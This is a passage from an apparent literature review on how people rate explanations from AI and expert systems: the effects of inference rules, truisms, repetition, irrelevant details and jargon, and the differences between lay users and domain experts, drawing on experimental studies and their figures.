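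A further comparison makes this alternative less likely. It used another version of the volcano page and a page about a ship dumping oil, and both the shorter and longer explanations included the inference rules. The longer ones added back the background knowledge and all the repetition, which raised the completeness rating from 4.70 to 6.39. On other pages, adding repetition without background knowledge had raised it only from 5.35 to 5.89. The comparison is imperfect because the pages differed, but it suggests that people valued the missing evidence even when they had the rules.

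### Inference rules and repetition

Inference rules had some of the largest effects. One page predicted that a cyclone would cause moderate damage to coastal cities. Both versions said that a tropical cyclone was nearby, that a wind speed of 130 km/h makes a cyclone category 2, and that moderate damage was therefore likely. The more complex version added one footnote: "A category 2 cyclone is likely to cause moderate damage to homes."

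Together, this footnote and a similar one on an asthma page raised the average completeness rating from 4.51 to 6.15 and the average trust rating from 5.10 to 6.15. Flatten Rules assumes that readers can infer the connection between the premises and the conclusion. Perhaps they could here, since the explanation goes straight from "category 2" to "moderate". But readers can guess that such a rule exists without knowing that it is true, and many participants may have known nothing about cyclone categories.

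Other comparisons probably exaggerate the value of the rules, because the software often deleted the explanation's final sentence along with them. For example, the blizzard explanation without its rule lists the four forecasts but omits the conclusion that a blizzard is likely, although that prediction appears at the top of the page. The cyclone and asthma pages provide better evidence, because both versions of each explanation include the conclusion.

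Blom and colleagues also compared explanations that had inference rules but no background knowledge with ones that had the reverse. All five averages favoured the explanations with rules, though the differences were less certain, with *p* between 0.05 and 0.24. About 56% of participants said that the version with rules contained helpful extra information. One of them found the fog explanation without its rule "disjointed", and liked that the other version mentioned fog and explained why these conditions could cause it. But the version with the rule omitted the fact that the skies would be clear, even though its footnote listed clear skies as a condition. On the cyclone page, another participant preferred the version without the rule because it gave the wind speed expected at landfall.

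The researchers attribute the preference for rules to coherence, meaning how well the causes in an explanation fit together. A list of forecasts leaves readers to find the connection between them, while a rule states it. The comments fit this account, but they don't show whether people valued the connection itself or learning something new about fog or cyclones.

Repetition had a more mixed effect than any other addition. When the longer version only repeated and combined statements from the shorter one, people rated it as more detailed and more complete, but average satisfaction fell from 5.57 to 5.14 and average trust from 5.70 to 5.46. Neither fall was statistically significant. The published statistic for satisfaction implies that 22 people scored the two versions differently, splitting 12 to 10. For the average to fall this far, those who preferred the shorter version must have scored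 the longer one more than two points lower on average. A minority seem to have strongly disliked the repetition, and many comments complained about it.

Blom and colleagues infer from this that people like detail only up to a point, and they write that the most complex explanation "was not well received". That is true of its satisfaction rating when the alternative left out only the repetition. But on the volcano and oil pages, the full version scored 6.45 for sufficient detail, the study's highest average for that statement. People there had to choose between too much repetition and too little evidence, and they seem to have minded the repetition less.

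Liedeker, Düsing, Nieveler and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate several types of explanation, such as ones that show how much each input contributed to a decision and ones that describe what would have changed it. They also report a "sweet spot", because greater complexity raised the perceived value of the explanations only up to a threshold. Their result concerns complexity in general, so it doesn't show whether familiar material makes an explanation too long.

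### What participants wrote

People's written answers support the claim about common sense more than their ratings do. Blom and colleagues report that around 75% of participants said the longer version of the heatwave and Paula Lands pages contained no additional information. The longer version did contain extra sentences, so participants were probably answering the question on the page, which asked about *helpful* information. About 65% gave the same answer about the pages that added only repetition.

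One participant wrote that the background knowledge added only "common sense level information that wasn't required" to the heatwave explanation, but also said that both versions did a very good job of explaining the prediction. People can notice that a sentence is unnecessary without thinking less of the explanation, which would account for both the comments and the scores.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) analysed 698 written responses about explanations of algorithmic decisions. In 135 of them, people based their preference on whether an explanation mentioned something they considered critical or unnecessary. These comments were mainly about decisions that required little specialist knowledge. Perhaps people are more willing to call a detail unnecessary when they feel able to judge the decision themselves.

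Blom and colleagues repeated the study with five people who had a defence background. These experts saw only maritime scenarios, so they never read the sentence about 35 degrees. They also preferred the more complex versions overall, mostly by a point or two. In their comments, all five wanted explanations that didn't repeat themselves, state common-sense knowledge or spell out every logical step. One complained that an explanation repeated several facts and made "only trivial inference steps".

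The five experts were more positive about the footnotes containing inference rules. One pointed out that illegal fishing, as technically defined, need not involve catching any fish. On some pages, for example, the offence was meeting another ship to transfer a catch without permission. The expert said that this was not at all obvious and that the conclusion made no sense without it. Not all five worked in the maritime field, so some may have been laypeople in fishing law.

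Most of the experts also used the footnotes to confirm things they already believed to be obvious, which seems to conflict with their wish to leave out common sense. They may have objected to the interruption rather than to the information, since the truisms were in the main text and the removable inference rules were in footnotes, which readers can skip. A footnoted rule can also show that the system reasoned as the experts would have, whereas few people would want to check that a program treats 35 as more than 24. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the study never put a truism in a footnote or moved a footnoted rule into the text.

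The researchers say they can't draw statistical conclusions from only five experts. The comments can help decide what to test, but they don't establish that experts in general need less background knowledge than other people.

### What the ratings leave open

People normally read one explanation at a time. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research, reports that people tend to prefer complex explanations when they can compare them with simple ones. Showing the versions side by side may therefore have helped the longer ones. It could also have hurt the truisms by making them stand out as the only difference between two paragraphs. A person who read only the longer heatwave explanation might not have noticed the sentence comparing the temperatures.

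The final question on each page may have added to this. After the first page, participants knew they would be asked whether the second explanation contained anything helpful, so they had a reason to look for what it added.

Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Participants didn't have to predict what the system would conclude if the humidity were low, or spot a mistake it had made.

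*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, in which jargon could make scientific explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. Readers assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. The longer explanations of Paula Lands's location contained phrases like "extended surface", and people may have thought these phrases made the explanations more complete, even if they couldn't use them. The humidity forecast, by contrast, supplied a premise that the conclusion needed, but only a test of understanding could show how much it helped.

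### Later work

The paper has been available as a preprint since March 2024 and appears to have no journal version or replication. The University of Queensland lists a 2025 article by the same team, but it is about contrastive explanations for tactical decisions.

A related study gives less encouraging results for long explanations. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, examined programs that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, a program needs a staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to why it got its own card has six parts, including that its colleague Ann was not in her office, where it could otherwise have made coffee, and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it preferred to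 use that one.

Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and that these answers led to more trust and a stronger sense of understanding. Giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse.

This method removes whatever is irrelevant to the choice between the two cards, whether or not the listener already knows it. The person asking might not know about Ann's absence, but it is irrelevant to their question. The humidity forecast was new and relevant, while the comparison of 35 with 24 was relevant but already known. Winikoff's results suggest that people don't need the irrelevant part of an explanation, but they don't show whether people mind a relevant part they already know.

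## Do people mark down other kinds of surplus information?

Philosophers disagree about whether more detail makes an explanation better. According to Bechlivanidis and colleagues, who review the dispute, Peter Railton thinks the ideal explanation would mention every relevant factor as precisely as possible, so leaving things out is a compromise, though a fair one.

Alan Garfinkel thought that leaving out details could improve an explanation, and he called explanations with too much detail "too true to be good". Suppose a driver in a blue shirt has an accident because he was going too fast. An explanation that cites his speed and his shirt won't apply to an equally fast driver in a red one. An explanation that cites only the speed covers both drivers and is more useful to anyone who wants to prevent accidents.

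Michael Strevens thinks an explanation is better without causes, even real ones, that make no difference to the fact being explained. For example, the moon's gravity pulls slightly on an apple falling from a tree, but the apple would still take about two seconds to reach the ground without the moon. Strevens would therefore leave the moon out of an explanation of why the fall takes about two seconds.

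His rule would keep the oxygen in the explanation of the barn fire, because the barn would not have burned without it. The rule covers which facts matter to the outcome, regardless of what the listener already knows. Information can therefore be surplus either because it is irrelevant or because the listener already knows it. Most experiments on surplus information have dealt with irrelevant information.

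### Irrelevant details

Four of the experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues tested irrelevant details, and people penalised such details in one of them. Blom and colleagues nevertheless take this work to show that people don't penalise irrelevant details.

In Experiment 1a, 61 people read a newspaper report about a landslide and rated three explanations of it on sliders from "poor" to "excellent". The concrete explanation repeated the causes exactly as the report gave them: soil particles 2/64 of an inch across, a slope of 37 degrees, and plants covering 13% of the hill. The abstract explanation described them as fine particles, a steep slope and sparse vegetation. The third added three irrelevant facts to the concrete version, including the colour of the particles and whether the plants were edible. Experiment 1b repeated the test with another 61 people and a report about a poor strawberry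 harvest.

In both experiments, people rated the explanation with irrelevant facts about as highly as the concrete one, and rated the abstract one lowest. When the researchers asked about each factor separately, people rated the irrelevant ones far lower as causes than the others, so they had not mistaken the irrelevant facts for causes.

The later experiments used 12 short stories each and compared two explanations at a time.

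| Experiment | Participants | Concrete explanation | Alternative | Rating of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 61 | 76.23 | Concrete, plus one irrelevant detail | 69.65 |
| 2b | 60 | 77.07 | Abstract | 67.26 |
| 3a | 44 | 74.66 | Concrete, plus one irrelevant detail | 73.71 |
| 3b | 36 | 68.18 | Abstract | 82.50 |

In one story in Experiment 2a, Michael has a road accident after drinking eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics at Joe's bar. Both explanations attributed the accident to the drinks, but one also included the bar. This time the irrelevant detail lowered the average rating by 6.58 points, and only two of the 12 explanations were rated higher with it.

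Bechlivanidis and colleagues considered two reasons for the change. The first experiments had removed three irrelevant facts at once, which might have made the explanation look bare. They had also included an abstract explanation that people disliked, which might have made anything more specific look good. Experiment 3a ruled out both. It added only one detail and had no abstract explanation, yet the averages were nearly equal and each version did better in about half of the stories.

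In both 2a and 3a, the effect of the detail varied reliably from story to story. An irrelevant detail therefore lowers an explanation's rating by a few points in some cases and not at all in others, and nobody has established which details lower it.

Some details that are irrelevant to the question being asked may help answer another. In one story in Experiment 3a, carbon dioxide gave a man breathing problems. The explanation did not need to say that he had breathed it in at the school where he worked, but the researchers point out that this detail helps readers picture what happened and could explain why children were in danger.

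Aronowitz and Lombrozo suggest in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation* that people tolerate irrelevant details more in stories than in general explanations. Someone might explain her move to New Jersey by saying that she ran into a friend at a bar, heard that the friend had lost her job, and began to worry about her own. Mentioning the bar does no harm in that story. But if she explained the move by unemployment rates in the two states, it would be odd to add that she heard about the recession in a bar. This is an intuition about examples, not an experimental result. If it is right, readers may be less tolerant of irrelevant details in a proof trace, which is much more like the unemployment explanation than the story.

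Participants also already knew the details in these experiments, because they had just read them in the story. In the first two experiments, they could see the key facts again while they rated the explanations. So three of the four experiments found no penalty for facts that were both irrelevant and already known. This is weaker evidence about truisms than it seems, since participants may have been judging how well the explanation would serve someone who had not read the story. Having just read which bar Michael drank in is also different from having known since childhood that fires need air.

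### Exact terms that readers can't interpret

People preferred exact wording in Experiments 1a, 1b and 2b. For example, the concrete explanation of Michael's accident listed his drinks, while the abstract one said he had consumed "an excessive amount of alcohol".

Experiment 3b reversed this preference by using terms that most people could not interpret. In one story, the two explanations for a warehouse fire were ethyl chloride and a highly flammable material. In another, the explanations were carbon dioxide "at a level of 3,000 ppm" and a very high level of carbon dioxide. Participants preferred the abstract explanation in 11 of the 12 stories, by an average of more than 14 points.

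The two experiments differ in what readers could work out for themselves. Nearly everyone knows that eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics are too much for a driver, so the list of drinks gives them all the information in "an excessive amount of alcohol", and more. But someone who has never heard of ethyl chloride can't work out from the name why there was a fire. They need to be told that it burns easily, which a chemist would find obvious. Here, leaving out what an expert takes for granted made the explanation worse for most readers.

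No participant saw an explanation that gave both the name and the property, such as "ethyl chloride, which is highly flammable", so the results don't show whether chemists would have rated this version lower than "ethyl chloride" alone.

Technical terms can also make an explanation more satisfying, but only if it was poor without them. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo tested this with circular, minimal and complete explanations in three studies of over 730 people each. One topic was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular explanation was little more than the claim that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. The minimal one gave part of a mechanism. The complete one described how chemicals from the candles enter the body, attach to genetic material and damage it.

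Cruz and Lombrozo then either added jargon such as "base excision repair" to each explanation or replaced plain words with it. The table shows how this changed the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Asterisks mark statistically reliable changes.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
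|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68* | +0.40* | −0.10 | −0.48* |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31* | −0.60* | −0.94* |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39* | −0.55* | −0.83* |

People were less satisfied with minimal and complete explanations when jargon replaced words they understood, which agrees with the ethyl chloride experiment. Jargon didn't have this effect on circular explanations, because they had noticeable gaps that people assumed the jargon filled.

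In a later study of 509 people, this happened even with invented words like "dryholysis". In another study, 512 people tried to write their own explanation after rating the original. This lowered their satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon by 0.42 points and slightly raised it for those without jargon.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

This line of research goes back to the 2008 study by Weisberg and others on irrelevant remarks about the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study's three groups as 81 novices, 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 experts. Each group rated good explanations and circular ones that only restated the finding. For the curse of knowledge, the good explanation was that people have trouble switching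 to another person's point of view, and the circular one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know.

Novices, students and experts all preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding an irrelevant remark raised novices' and students' ratings of the circular explanations. Experts found good explanations less satisfying with the remark than without it, so they marked down surplus information.

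It is hard to say how much of the remark was new to anyone. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that the remark was irrelevant mainly because it restated the description in neuroscientific terms. For a novice, it put familiar content in unfamiliar words and added some new information about the frontal lobe. An expert may have known all of it.

Väth and colleagues repeated the study online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience lecturers and professors. The remark again helped mostly among people with less expertise. They also collected ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students in a lecture course between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the remark and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored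 close to zero either way.

These students were not neuroscientists, yet they too rated the good explanation lower when it contained the remark. However, this was a single example, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. In their online study, ratings varied between topics about as much as they did between good and circular explanations.

Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments on the subject, with 13,800 participants, and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild positive effect on average. The effect was stronger when participants could compare material with and without it. This is another reason to suspect that the side-by-side format affected the ratings in Blom and colleagues' study.

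Irrelevant neuroscience may appeal to people partly because it makes explanations longer. In the first study in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people found explanations more satisfying both when they were longer and when they included irrelevant neuroscience. If people prefer longer explanations, a truism might raise an explanation's rating slightly by adding words but also lower it by being obvious, and the average rating wouldn't show the two effects separately.

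### Additional causes and steps

People tend to welcome additional causes. Zemla and colleagues (2017) collected 24 answers to eight questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each of 235 participants read one answer and rated its quality and 20 other attributes.

Answers with more separate causes got better ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did longer ones (0.60). But the average number of steps between a cause and the outcome made almost no difference (0.08). Ratings also depended much more on how well the parts of an answer fitted together (0.82) than on how well it fitted what the reader already knew (0.47).

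These correlations could arise because people who are good at explaining also write longer answers, so Zemla and colleagues ran an experiment with 90 people and six questions. One question was why China's population was still growing despite the one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people, another was that people were living longer and rich couples could afford the fines, and a third combined the two.

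Each participant saw only one of the three explanations for any question, so they could not compare them. Even so, 75 of the 90 gave the joined explanations higher ratings on average. Participants had also said beforehand how many causes a good answer should include, and most of the joined explanations included more than that. No joined explanation scored lower than either of its halves.

Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. That might favour mentioning oxygen, since a match doesn't make a fire inevitable without it. But many of the reasons added in the experiment were probably news to the participants, and none were things everyone takes for granted, such as the fact that Chinese couples were still having children.

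Other experiments have found that people prefer simple explanations. Lim (2018) proposes that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains, and reports five studies that support this.

People's sense that an explanation is complete also depends on how its parts connect. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani (2018) note that no explanation is strictly complete, because one can always ask what caused the first cause. To explain why some explanations still seem more complete than others, they propose that people build a mental model of the causes and effects, and consider the explanation complete if everything fits into a single model.

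In their first experiment, 51 people acted as teachers grading students' explanations of imaginary things, such as why a factory device called a Zindo narrows an aperture. They used a scale from 1 ("definitely incomplete") to 5 ("definitely complete").

| Structure of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 |
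| A causes C | 2.71 |

The theory correctly predicted that people would find the chain from A through B to C more complete than the other two-part explanations, and a second experiment with 50 people confirmed this. The theory did not predict the low score for the one-step explanation. In *New theory on explanatory completeness*, Khemlani summarises later experiments in which people also judged explanations less complete if they left a causal link unspecified, as in "A causes X and B causes C".

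Adding the middle step to "A causes C" raised the rating by 0.85 points. Zindos don't exist, so nobody could have supplied that step from memory. The result therefore applies to readers like the orchard owner's nephew, who lack the relevant knowledge, and is weak evidence about readers who already have it, like his aunt.

### Relevant information that readers already know

The table sorts the main results by whether the additional information was relevant to the question and whether the reader already had it.

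| | New to most readers | Already known |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Further causes and missing evidence raised ratings | Few tests, with no clear penalty |
| Irrelevant | Remarks about the brain raised novices' ratings of poor explanations | Story details made no difference in three experiments and lowered ratings in one |

Jargon doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cells. "Base excision repair" is relevant to the cancer and new to most readers, but they can't use it.

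The truisms discussed here belong in the top right cell. Outside the work of Blom and colleagues, the closest test is *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* (Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, 2022). The researchers showed 150 people diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, on eight topics such as why hair turns grey. Another group had already answered open questions about such topics. The researchers removed the cause this group had mentioned most often from some diagrams (ageing, for grey hair) and the one mentioned least often from others (illness).

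Participants rated the diagrams from 0 to 6.

| Question | Best-known cause missing | Complete diagram | Least-known cause missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust the information? | 3.95 | 4.27 | 4.50 |
| Do you believe the relationships shown? | 4.23 | 4.55 | 4.72 |
| Does it fit what you already know? | 4.01 | 4.29 | 4.62 |
| Could you explain it to a friend? | 4.03 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Would it help you make decisions? | 3.63 | 3.90 | 4.01 |

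Nearly everyone knows that hair turns grey with age, yet people gave the diagram lower ratings on every question when it left this out. They were also more likely to attribute the omission to ignorance. On average, participants chose this reason 28.7% of the time when the best-known cause was missing, compared with 18.3% when the least-known cause was missing.

Leaving out the least-known cause improved the ratings for trust, fit and ease of explaining. This seems to conflict with the finding that people welcome additional causes. The difference may be that the explanations of China's population included how each cause worked, while the diagrams only linked causes to effects with arrows. An arrow from "illness" to "grey hair" gives a doubtful reader no reason to believe the link.

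Kleinberg and colleagues' findings don't show that people want explanations to include truisms. The researchers chose the best-known causes by asking people why things happen and counting what they mentioned. Ageing is the first cause of grey hair many people would give, so leaving it out of a diagram is like leaving the match out of an explanation of the barn fire. People don't mention background causes like oxygen when asked. The equivalent for grey hair might be that a person needs to have hair, and the study didn't test that.

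Their second experiment is more informative about obvious steps. The researchers drew new diagrams with longer chains of causes, then removed a step from the beginning or end of a chain. Among 149 participants, this made no reliable difference to any of the five ratings. Average trust, for example, was 3.95 for the complete diagrams, 3.94 without the last step before the outcome and 3.90 without the first step. When participants saw the missing step, their most common explanation, at over 40%, was that the rest of the diagram had implied it.

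People minded when a step was missing from the workings of a Zindo, but on familiar topics they didn't mind the absence of a step they could fill in for themselves. They didn't mind seeing that step either, since they rated the complete and incomplete diagrams of familiar topics the same. The experiment doesn't show whether each participant knew each step beforehand. Some may have decided that a step was implied only after the researchers pointed it out.

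People also seem to like explanations that include what the compared cases have in common. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, participants preferred to cite several factors that together were enough to produce the effect, rather than only the factor that differed. If this holds generally, people might like "someone dropped a match where there was straw and air" more than contrast-based theories predict. However, they may feel differently about a shared factor they have just read about in a story than about one they have always taken for granted.

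*Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) tested combinations of causes with a game of chance. A player, John, draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. The chances of drawing a coloured ball from the urns are 5%, 50% and 95%. John draws three coloured balls, and participants rate how far they agree that he won because of one draw, two of them, or all three.

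Among the 356 people in the analysis, the most popular pair combined the 50% urn with the 95% urn. Participants preferred to add the almost certain draw, even though the 5% draw was much more surprising. An expected cause can evidently be worth mentioning alongside another one. Unlike the oxygen in a barn fire, however, the 95% draw wasn't necessary for John to win.

Konuk and colleagues also found that people preferred the full list of three draws in this experiment, though in a second experiment they did not always prefer the longest list. The question about all three draws always came last, which may have affected the answers.

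In most of these studies, the known information was either something people readily name as a cause or something they had just read. The exceptions were the sentence comparing 35 degrees with 24 and 25, and the remark in Hilton's review about the money in John's pocket. People take both for granted and would normally leave them unsaid.

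## How do lay users and domain experts differ in the background they need?

Lay users and domain experts differ mainly in domain knowledge. An orchard owner, for example, knows the temperature at which apple blossom dies, but her nephew doesn't. The strongest evidence on how stating such knowledge affects each group comes from research on learning, which measures what people can do after a lesson as well as what they think of it.

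### Expertise reversal

Teaching that helps beginners may not help people who know more about the subject, and can even hold them back. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, traces it to the limits of working memory, the information a person can hold in mind and work on at once.

According to *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of a paper by Kalyuga and others, beginners need guidance because they lack *schemas*, organised knowledge of how to approach a type of task. Without guidance, they easily have too much to keep in mind. More experienced learners already have the schemas, but they still have to process any guidance they are given, which takes attention they could have used for something new.

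Kalyuga gives the example of Shakespeare experts who received explanatory notes with the text. They reported a higher mental load because they cross-checked the notes as well as reading them.

Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a meta-analysis from 2025 by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. They combined 176 results from 60 studies, with almost 6,000 participants, to compare teaching that gives more support with teaching that gives less. They expressed each result as a standardised difference:

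d = (average score with more support − average score with less support) / standard deviation

Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with more support (*d* = 0.505), while learners with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less support (*d* = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with more support would outscore about 69% of beginners with less, and the average knowledgeable learner with less support would outscore about 67% of those with more.

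The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. The figures cover whole ways of teaching, so −0.428 does not measure the effect of one redundant sentence. They also don't show a threshold at which a teacher should drop the basics, since both knowledge and support come in degrees.

The cause is less certain than the effect. Learning and the Brain points out that knowledgeable learners have working memory to spare, so extra information doesn't always burden them and may even give them new ideas. Motivation could also explain the effect, because people who already know the basics may feel that the extra help takes away their freedom. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, Rey and Buchwald note that researchers have proposed various explanations, and they designed an experiment to test working memory load against motivation. If redundant sentences in a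 written explanation take up working memory, they should do some harm whenever people read them, but if the problem is a loss of freedom, they should do little harm to a reader who can skip them.

Another difficulty is that people who know a lot about a subject may also be more able or more interested in it. Researchers avoided this problem in an experiment with 93 students by creating the expertise themselves. They randomly assigned each student one of two introductory statistics texts, one of which had extra examples and illustrations to produce "experts". The students then used a data analysis program with or without explanations of its results. One explanation was that a regression coefficient shows how much the predicted value increases when the predictor rises by one point.

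The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. This suggests that knowledge itself can change how useful an explanation is. But the students treated as experts had only read a better introduction, so their expertise was far more limited than that of someone who has grown apples for decades.

### Texts that leave gaps

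McNamara and colleagues argued in 1996 that readers who know the topic benefit when a writer leaves them to make connections for themselves. Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) reports that they concluded overly explicit writing is "not only annoying" but also stops readers from actively processing the text.

Their argument rests on two things a reader can take from a text. The *textbase* is a network of the ideas the text states. The *situation model* combines those ideas with what the reader already knows, and people need it to solve problems or draw conclusions that go beyond the text. If a text spells out every connection, readers can build a good textbase with little effort. If it leaves gaps, readers have to fill them from their own knowledge, which connects the new ideas to the old ones but isn't possible for people who lack that knowledge.

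Long, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* that the data do not clearly support this theory. They found three patterns in the results of McNamara and colleagues on tests that require a situation model: gaps made no difference to anyone, helped knowledgeable readers without affecting the others, or helped knowledgeable readers and harmed the others. The results therefore differ on whether gaps help, but gaps did not harm knowledgeable readers in any of the three patterns.

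Long and colleagues ran their own experiments with summaries of *Star Trek* episodes, which suit the question because some students know a great deal about the series and others almost nothing. One version of each summary included background a newcomer would need, such as the characters' full names, jobs and relationships, and what a warp drive is. The other version omitted this background and might refer to one character as Geordi, LaForge and "the chief engineer" without saying that these were the same person.

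In the first experiment, 108 students read six summaries. They then picked out the sentences they had read from a list and said whether they vividly remembered reading each one or just knew that they had. The sentences were the same in both versions of the summaries. The analysis compared the 32 students who knew most about *Star Trek* with the 32 who knew least.

The second experiment had 240 students and compared the 96 who knew most with the 96 who knew least. It measured memory without asking people how vivid it was. After reading two stories, students sometimes had to say "yes" to sentences from either story, and sometimes only to sentences from the second. Someone who recollects that a sentence came from the first story will say "yes" under the first instruction and "no" under the second. Someone who merely finds it familiar will tend to say "yes" both times. For sentences from the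 first story, the researchers could therefore estimate recollection as:

R = P("yes" when either story counts) − P("yes" when only the second counts)

| Readers | Sentences vividly remembered, with background | Without background | Recollection (R), with background | Without background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew *Star Trek* well | 61% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Knew little about it | 53% | 54% | 0.47 | 0.41 |

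Students who knew the series remembered more when the summary left out what they already knew. The differences in the bottom row were not statistically reliable, so the background didn't detectably help the students who lacked it. Long and colleagues had expected this, because the stories were about war, romance and murder, which people can follow without knowing the series.

These experiments come close to comparing explanations with and without domain knowledge, but they measured memory rather than understanding. Long and colleagues suggest that a sentence may have reminded fans of the original episode, and that the fans later remembered being reminded. This would make the sentence easier to remember, but it wouldn't show that fans understood the summary better.

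Later studies of school and college texts have weakened the case for leaving gaps. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg, McNamara and colleagues, 2020), 511 high school students took a reading test about either ecosystems or women's suffrage. The researchers made two versions of the texts by adding or removing linking words and repeated terms. Students' prior knowledge strongly predicted their scores, but average scores were almost the same for both versions: 15.2 and 15.0 points out of 33 for ecosystems, and 11.2 and 11.4 for women's suffrage. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the edits depended on what students already knew. They suggest that the edits may not have affected the passages tested, or that the test's structure gave enough help to make up for the gaps.

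Reading skill may also matter. In an earlier experiment with 143 college students, gaps helped less skilled readers who knew the subject. Skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the more explicit text, possibly because they make connections without needing gaps to prompt them.

Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010) provide some support for this in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*. They had readers explain the text to themselves while reading. The quality of these explanations was generally more closely related to comprehension when the text left gaps, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge. Gaps seem to help when readers fill them, and having the right knowledge makes that possible but doesn't guarantee it.

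### From lessons to single explanations

A student reads a textbook to use its contents later, while the orchard owner reads a frost warning to decide what to do that night. If the program leaves out a step, working it out may help her remember it better, but this is little use to her while the temperature is falling. The benefits of leaving gaps therefore seem unlikely to carry over to most explanations of single decisions, though they might carry over to a program that trains new growers.

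Redundancy is probably a problem in explanations too, though a smaller one than in lessons. A lesson may spend many minutes on things a student knows, while a redundant sentence in an explanation takes seconds to read. But someone who supervises a system all day may read the same sentence hundreds of times, and could end up giving it as much attention as a student gives an unnecessary lesson. None of the rating studies discussed so far followed people long enough to test this.

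The results for beginners carry over better because the reason for them is the same in both settings. The nephew can't judge a frost warning without knowing roughly when blossom dies, whether he reads it in a textbook or on a screen. But the *Star Trek* experiments suggest that outsiders may not need domain knowledge if everyday knowledge is enough to make sense of the text.

Research on expertise is less useful for common-sense knowledge. It compares people who know a subject with people who don't, but adults don't differ in whether they know that minus 3 is colder than minus 2. The learners in these studies also received guidance on material they were still studying, so the results are weak evidence that adults would do better if an explanation left out a fact like this.

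### Knowledge of the field and knowledge of AI

In research on explaining systems, "expert" can mean different things. If the nephew writes software for a living, he may understand how the frost program works better than his aunt does but know nothing about apples. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI, because each affects what people want from an explanation. AI experts ask for more specific information on how a model was trained and tested. Domain experts want brief answers they can act on, without explanations of concepts from their own field.

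*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most studies described what participants knew about the medical domain but did not assess what they knew about AI. Only nine of the 116 groups of participants had knowledge of both. All but seven of the studies mainly recruited people with formal medical knowledge, so they provide little evidence about patients.

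Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, interviewed 12 people with different levels of AI expertise. Each saw a book recommendation with a diagram of lines linking readers to the books they had rated. People who knew the book or its author could readily say whether the recommendation suited them. Those who didn't either failed to understand it or asked about the genre and author first. This was true regardless of how much they knew about AI.

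These people lacked ordinary knowledge about books, which an AI expert is no more likely to have than anyone else. In a follow-up with 66 people, AI expertise made no reliable difference to how well they understood the explanations overall or which type they preferred. Only 11 of the 66 were non-experts, so the study could have missed a real difference.

AI expertise affects how people interpret an explanation that requires it. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed people three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. All three took the same steps, but one gave reasons for each step in ordinary language, another only said what it was doing, and the third displayed Q-values, numbers that estimate how useful each possible action would be in the current situation.

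People with and without a background in AI both put too much faith in the numbers in explanations, though for different reasons. Those with the background were more prone to this, even though they were better placed to know what information was missing. An explanation that relies on experts to fill in the gaps can therefore lead them to read more into it than it contains.

### What domain experts look for

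Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, recorded which explanations insolvency professionals chose when several kinds were available. The 64 partners or managers and 82 more junior professionals used a working computer system to help them with a complex judgment.

While users entered information, the system offered general explanations, such as how different pieces of evidence relate to each other. It offered explanations of its recommendation afterward. It also offered definitions.

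| Junior staff used more | Partners and managers used more |
|---|---|
| General explanations before the recommendation | Explanations after the recommendation |
| Definitions and other factual knowledge | Explanations of procedure |
| Explanations of how to begin solving the problem | |

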